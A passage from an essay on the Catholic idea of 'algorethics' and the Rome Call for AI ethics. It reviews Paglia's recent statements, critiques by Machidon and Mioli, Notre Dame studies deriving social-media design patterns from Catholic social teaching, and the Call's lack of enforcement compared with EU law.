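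So people can agree on rights while disagreeing about their foundation in many of the cases that algorethics deals with, such as discrimination, secrecy and surveillance. Such agreement is least reliable where technology changes human beings themselves, and Paglia's recent work has moved towards those cases.

### The argument in 2026

Two of Paglia's books show the shift. According to a bookseller's description of *L'algoritmo della vita* ("The algorithm of life"), the Church is answering a growing need for spiritual direction as data multiplies, and the Rome Call is the Academy's practical response. Paglia makes a similar argument in his speeches. When he presented the book to people from business and public institutions in March 2025, the discussion focused on the need for "ethical and conscious" technological progress, according to Prima Pagina News' *Libri* (2025). His newer book, *La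 vita e l'attesa* ("Life and waiting"), is about old age, death, resurrection and eternal life.

In an interview with Galeazzi prompted by the newer book, Paglia called for a "new humanism", as he had in 2020. Science and technology are growing more powerful, he said, while politics, ethics and law are less and less able to provide mature rules that protect the human. This time his opponents were a group of technology billionaires who want to defeat ageing or death. He cited Peter Thiel, a founder of the data company Palantir, who rejects the "ideology" that everyone must die, and Elon Musk, who thinks semi-immortality is easy to achieve because the body ages like a program that biologists could change.

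Paglia's deeper disagreement is about what it means to resemble God. In Genesis, human beings are made in God's image from the beginning, so even a short or dependent life has full dignity. Paglia contrasts this with an idea he finds in the historian Aldo Schiavone, that likeness to God comes at the end, as something humanity chooses and earns through technology. If people had to earn their dignity this way, those who could not afford the technology might seem less than fully human, which is a serious concern even for someone who does not believe in God.

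Paglia is less fair to Mark Zuckerberg, whom he groups with the others for promising 3 billion dollars over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century. Healing passed Paglia's own test in 2020, and someone can want to cure every disease without wanting to live for ever. Much of this argument also concerns biology more than algorithms. Its link with algorethics is his proposed remedy, which is to humanise technology rather than block it or leave it alone.

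In July, Paglia discussed *Magnifica Humanitas* on Radio Radicale, in a conversation built around the encyclical's images of Babel and Jerusalem. Babel, whose people try to build a tower to heaven, stands for concentrated power, uniformity and the loss of limits, while Jerusalem stands for shared responsibility and cooperation. These images suit his case better than the forbidden fruit does, because a tower is a collective project and the danger he calls algocracy lies more in organisations than in one person's disobedience. The conversation also covered the line between care and enhancement, and the need for common rules on civil and military AI.

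Paglia's most recent statement of his view is a video interview from 26 November. Macaluso (2026), in *L'IA sia al servizio dell'umano, non viceversa*, introduces it by asking what responsibility AI has in the processes of knowledge. The question is awkward for Paglia, who has said that AI has no responsibility at all. He spoke about the need for ethical reflection, the value of critical thinking and innovation that serves people. Critical thinking can help someone notice that a fluent answer is wrong, but a patient can't use it to find out what data a hospital used to train its program.

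## How algorethics has been received and criticised

The idea of algorethics has spread further than the word. People outside the Vatican who use the word include Italy's prime minister, a computer scientist in Slovenia and a lawyer who works in the Church's courts, but even at the Vatican some people write about AI without using it. The scholars who have criticised algorethics most directly agree that ethics should begin at the design stage, but doubt that design can achieve enough.

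### The word in later Vatican documents

In January 2025 the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education published *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a long note on artificial and human intelligence. It opens by describing intelligence as a gift from God and an essential part of how he made people in his image. In *Algor-etica e moral-algo in difesa dell'umano nell'era delle IA*, an article in an Italian journal on church and state, the church lawyer Mioli (2026) says the note never explicitly mentions algorethics. He still thinks the idea is present throughout, and he matches passages in the note to each of the Rome Call's six principles.

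The match is weaker evidence of influence than it looks, because almost any text on AI ethics would overlap with the Call. Mioli himself cites a study of 84 documents on the subject in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and colleagues found five values in more than half: transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. A closer link is the note's demand that people evaluate both the purpose of an AI system and the means it uses, since its developers' view of the world goes into the product. This is ethics by design, though the note does not use the term. Paglia's Academy was not one of the two departments behind the note.

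Pope Leo XIV has made a similar point, telling AI developers that every design choice expresses a vision of humanity. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026, has drawn attention to Catholic social teaching, the older tradition on which Paglia also relies. In *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025, since revised to take account of the encyclical), Conwill, Levis Scheirer and colleagues write that it has aroused interest in this teaching well beyond the Catholic world. The Church is also still talking to AI companies, and the Vatican invited Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, to speak at the encyclical's release.

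### Recommender systems

Recommender systems, the programs that choose the next video or post, are a hard case for algorethics because they can do harm while working exactly as their owners intend. In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) calls algorethics necessary but inadequate for dealing with them. He argues that they reduce a person to a profile of past behaviour and use it to predict what will hold that person's attention. He cites a 2023 Amnesty International study in which TikTok quickly led users interested in mental health to material that romanticised self-harm. He also cites internal documents in which TikTok employees acknowledged that the company built its algorithm to maximise engagement, even at the expense of users' mental health.

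Machidon adds that nobody has settled which values engineers should build in, a problem known as value alignment, and he finds each of the main proposals incomplete. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, would look for principles that people with different beliefs can all endorse, instead of a single true morality. Machidon fears that this leads to relativism, since cultures understand fairness differently. Other researchers would involve the public in design, but that doesn't settle which value should take priority when two conflict. Still others would have the machine infer people's values from their behaviour. That seems especially risky for a recommender system, because people may keep scrolling even when they badly want to stop.

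If Machidon's objection to Gabriel succeeded, it would also count against the Rome Call, which relies on the same kind of agreement. But people can agree on a rule without thinking that their agreement makes it right. The practical difficulty remains, since engineers in two countries could accept the same principle and build different systems. Machidon puts some hope in SteerLM, a method from the chip company Nvidia that lets people adjust a language model's behaviour while it is running. This is useful, but people still have to decide how the model should behave.

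Even a value that engineers have turned into a number may change nothing. Suppose a system can show a teenager one of two videos. Video A would keep her watching for 10 minutes and leave her feeling worse, which the engineers score as −2 for well-being. Video B would hold her for 6 minutes and leave her feeling slightly better, a score of +1. The system adds the minutes to *w* times the well-being score, where *w* is the weight that the company gives to her well-being, and shows the video with the higher total. (The figures are invented.)

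| Weight *w* | Total for A | Total for B | Video shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | A |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | B |

The system switches to B only when *w* is greater than 4/3. If *w* were 1, the company could truthfully say that its algorithm considers well-being, but the teenager would still see the same video. Benanti's demand for computable values would give the company a reason to include *w*, but it would still have an incentive to keep *w* low if it earns money from every minute watched.

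Machidon therefore wants laws that require certain designs, because he doesn't expect platforms to adopt them voluntarily. Platforms would have to show people more varied material and give them more control over it, with extra protection for children. He also wants research into how recommender systems harm people, and he wants schools to teach students about AI, much as many teach bicycle safety.

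These proposals go beyond algorethics only if algorethics is a purely technical programme. Machidon says at the start of his paper that it covers every stage from research to governance. The Rome Call also includes education and regulation, and Paglia wanted ethics to begin with investment, when a company decides whether to make its money from people's attention. Machidon's claim that recommender systems *inherently* reduce human complexity to numbers is also doubtful. If that were the main wrong, his own improved systems would have the same fault. The harm seems to come mostly from what a company does with a user's profile, which the company can change.

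His best point is that there is no standard way to test whether a recommender system respects people's autonomy. Without one, a company can't prove that it has followed Paglia's advice, and a regulator can't easily show that another company has ignored it.

### Catholic social teaching as design patterns

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame have tried to answer the complaint that principles do not lead to designs by deriving designs from Catholic social teaching. In *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) worked out what six of its principles would mean for social media, then compared the features of X, TikTok, BeReal, Gmail and Discord with them. They used this comparison to write seven design patterns, or reusable solutions to common design problems. One pattern, "Chats Over Feeds", reflects their view that Gmail's private, finite messages respect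 human dignity and that the endless feeds of X and TikTok violate it.

They then interviewed 24 technologists, 18 of them Catholic, without telling them which principles lay behind each pattern. All 24 thought that sending only essential notifications would have a positive effect overall, and 21 thought the same about explaining recommendations and letting users adjust them. Opinion on "Chats Over Feeds" was more divided, with 12 in favour, 11 ambivalent and one against. The least popular pattern was "No Lurking", which hides other people's posts until the user has posted something. Thirteen participants thought it would do more harm than good, often because people learn by reading before they post.

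The researchers scored how well the patterns expressed each principle by counting how often participants mentioned related benefits and subtracting the related concerns. Solidarity scored poorly because small private groups cut people off from strangers and unfamiliar views. This result is useful for assessing Paglia's case, which lists dignity and solidarity side by side, because a design that serves one can damage the other. But the scores are based on what participants talked about, sorted by the researchers' own judgement, and nobody tested a platform built entirely on these patterns.

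The researchers also asked eight participants with relevant industry experience whether companies would use the patterns. All eight thought the patterns would be good for people, but five doubted that the big technology companies would adopt them, because many of the patterns resist designs that make money. The researchers share this doubt and put their hopes in open-source and community-run services. The study's method suits Paglia well, but its conclusion is discouraging for him because his approach was to work with the biggest companies from the inside.

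In their later study, Conwill and colleagues asked whether it matters who translates the principles. They recruited eight theologians who specialise in Catholic social teaching and eight software engineers with no strong religious affiliation. Each received a handout describing the six principles, the seven social media patterns and five more for language models. For each principle, participants chose the patterns they would use and explained why.

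The two groups mostly agreed. Wherever their choices differed by three people or more, more theologians than engineers had chosen the pattern. All eight theologians connected clear, adjustable recommendations with human dignity, compared with three engineers. Seven theologians but only two engineers thought that a language model which works equally well in different languages serves solidarity. Theologians also understood subsidiarity more broadly. Four theologians and one engineer said that it can require those at the top to protect individuals, and one theologian did not see it "simply as a value of decentralization".

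Only three of the differences in choice of pattern were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 72 pairings of principle and pattern, chance alone could produce up to three or four such results, so the consistent direction of the differences is better evidence than any one of them. The researchers conclude that a short explanation gives engineers most of what they need and that theologians can add something. This modestly supports Paglia's wish to involve people with different skills.

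The most revealing participant was a historian of Catholic social teaching, whom the researchers had recruited thinking she was a theologian. She understood the principles much as the theologians did, but for almost every principle she chose no patterns. She explained that historians keep to a source's original intention, whereas theologians are more comfortable with new applications. If two experts can agree on what a principle means and disagree this much about its use, the principle alone does not determine the design. The study also started from patterns that researchers had already derived from Catholic social teaching, so it shows only that people can recognise the principles in existing designs, which is easier than inventing the designs.

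### Chatbots that seem human

All eight theologians thought that making chatbots less human-like serves human dignity. Mioli shares this concern, which leads him to call algorethics a necessary but insufficient guardrail. He argues that it can limit what a machine does but cannot reach the user's conscience or decide how the user relates to the machine.

He supports this with research on how chatbots talk. One group of researchers identified nineteen kinds of expression that make a program's text seem human. Another group found that, in more than half of cases, most human-like behaviours first appear only after several exchanges. An engineer who tests only single answers could therefore miss much of the problem. Mioli warns that people may confide private information, trust bad medical advice or become emotionally dependent.

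People have been growing attached to conversational programs since at least 1966, when Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. The Rome Call requires that people know when they are dealing with a machine, but her case suggests that knowing this does not always prevent attachment.

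Mioli proposes a second guardrail, *moral-algo*, which is ethical and pastoral guidance for people who use AI. It includes some experimental rules for writing to a chatbot. The user tells the chatbot to call itself "the system" and avoids addressing it as a person, which means omitting courtesies. He argues that politeness brings little benefit anyway, and cites a study in which language models answered 80.8% of multiple-choice questions correctly with very polite wording, 82.2% with neutral wording and 84.4% with very rude wording.

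In February and March 2026 he gave the rules to lawyers on a course in Ravenna, students in Padua and people taking an online course, and he describes their informal feedback as encouraging. This feedback is thin evidence and does not show that the rules reduce dependence. Lawyers on a training course are probably not the people most at risk, and someone who uses a chatbot out of loneliness has little reason to tell it to sound like a machine.

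A defender of algorethics can reply that a chatbot's manner is a design choice. Mioli says companies originally made chatbots human-like to attract customers. Companies could instead make them plainer by default, which would also protect people who have never heard of his rules. Part of his own remedy, telling a chatbot to call itself "the system", also works by changing what the machine produces. He is still right that design can't do everything, as Weizenbaum's secretary shows. Paglia would probably agree, since he also wanted people to learn critical consumption.

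According to Mioli, Benanti wrote in December 2025 that an AI agent's small errors accumulate over a long series of steps, so a human being must stay involved in its decisions. If each of 100 independent steps succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects any mistakes, the whole task succeeds only about 37% of the time. But an agent that checks and repairs its own work can do much better, so accumulated error is a weak reason for keeping people involved. A stronger reason is that even a perfectly reliable agent may be pursuing a bad aim.

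### Promises without penalties

The Rome Call names no monitor, sets no deadline and provides for no penalty. A company could therefore sign it to improve its image without changing what it does, a practice known as ethics washing. The Call is also one of many sets of AI guidelines. An inventory had counted 173 by April 2020, and a company can choose the least demanding. Mioli notes that the philosopher Luciano Floridi has warned of the confusion and abuse such abundance can bring.

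Paglia has partly answered this suspicion. His trust in Brad Smith and his insistence on the Academy's freedom help defend the Academy's motives, but they are not evidence of what Microsoft did afterwards. His 2021 warning about profit-centred business ethics shows that he saw the danger, but it applies equally to the Call.

His best answer is his call for international legal regulation, which would also bind the rivals that worried Smith. Francis asked for a binding international treaty. On this view, the Call prepares the way for law, and the history of the EU's AI Act of 2024 offers some support. Mioli traces the Act back to expert guidelines in 2019, a European Commission white paper in February 2020 and recommendations from the European Parliament that October. But those texts led to a law because European institutions with the power to make one took them up, and the Academy has no such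 power over Microsoft. The Vatican's own guidelines, in force since January 2025, prohibit several uses of AI, but they apply only to the administration of Vatican City, which it governs.

A company that broke its promise under the Rome Call would risk only embarrassment, whereas the EU can enforce the AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

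Enforceable law has its own gaps. Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and by February 2024 the Commission was investigating whether TikTok's design was addictive. Yet Machidon complains that current rules deal mainly with transparency and risk assessment, and do not make platforms give up designs that maximise engagement. The law may also fail to address Paglia's question about which projects deserve investment.

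There is no good evidence that signing the Call changed what Microsoft or IBM did. Paglia talks about meetings, signatures and growing support, but he does not name a product that either company changed or dropped as a result. Both companies announced limits on selling facial recognition in June 2020, less than four months after the Call had singled out the technology, but the protests then under way over the police killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and announced the decision in a letter to Congress about racial justice. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law.

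In June 2023 the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture and Santa Clara University in California also published more practical guidance, a handbook on turning ethical principles into company procedures. The handbook is useful to managers who already want to act well, but it gives others no new reason to do so.

### Doubts about the concept

Neither Machidon nor Mioli wants to abandon algorethics, but their work raises doubts about the concept, starting with its name. "Algorethics" sounds like an ethics that belongs to algorithms, and Benanti's talk of making values computable encourages that reading. Mioli insists that building ethical limits into a machine does not make it a moral agent, and that the instructions of algorethics are first of all for the people who build the machine. Francis came close to saying that even a focus on builders was too narrow. In his message for the 2024 World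 Day of Peace, he repeated his warning against relying on designers' good intentions and asked for bodies to examine new ethical questions and protect the people AI affects, an approach that involves institutions as much as algorithms.

It is also unclear how algorethics differs from AI ethics in general, and the term means very little if it covers every attempt to make AI ethical. Floridi compared six influential statements from 2017 and 2018 and reduced them to five principles, four of which came from bioethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. The fifth was that people should be able to understand an AI system and know who is responsible for it. The Rome Call's principles add little to these, though the overlap with bioethics makes the Academy for Life a less surprising sponsor. Mioli uses the term even more broadly when he describes the European Parliament's 2020 recommendations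 as inspired by algorethics, without showing that its members took anything from Benanti.

Algorethics remains distinctive mainly for its Catholic view of the person, which a secular critic might see as a reason to stay away. In the first Notre Dame study, Conwill and colleagues asked an atheist and an agnostic about the principles behind their designs, and both said the principles fitted their own values. One added that a Catholic might put more emphasis on the nuclear family. Two people can't speak for non-believers in general, and they were judging social media, where few of the Church's more contested teachings arise.
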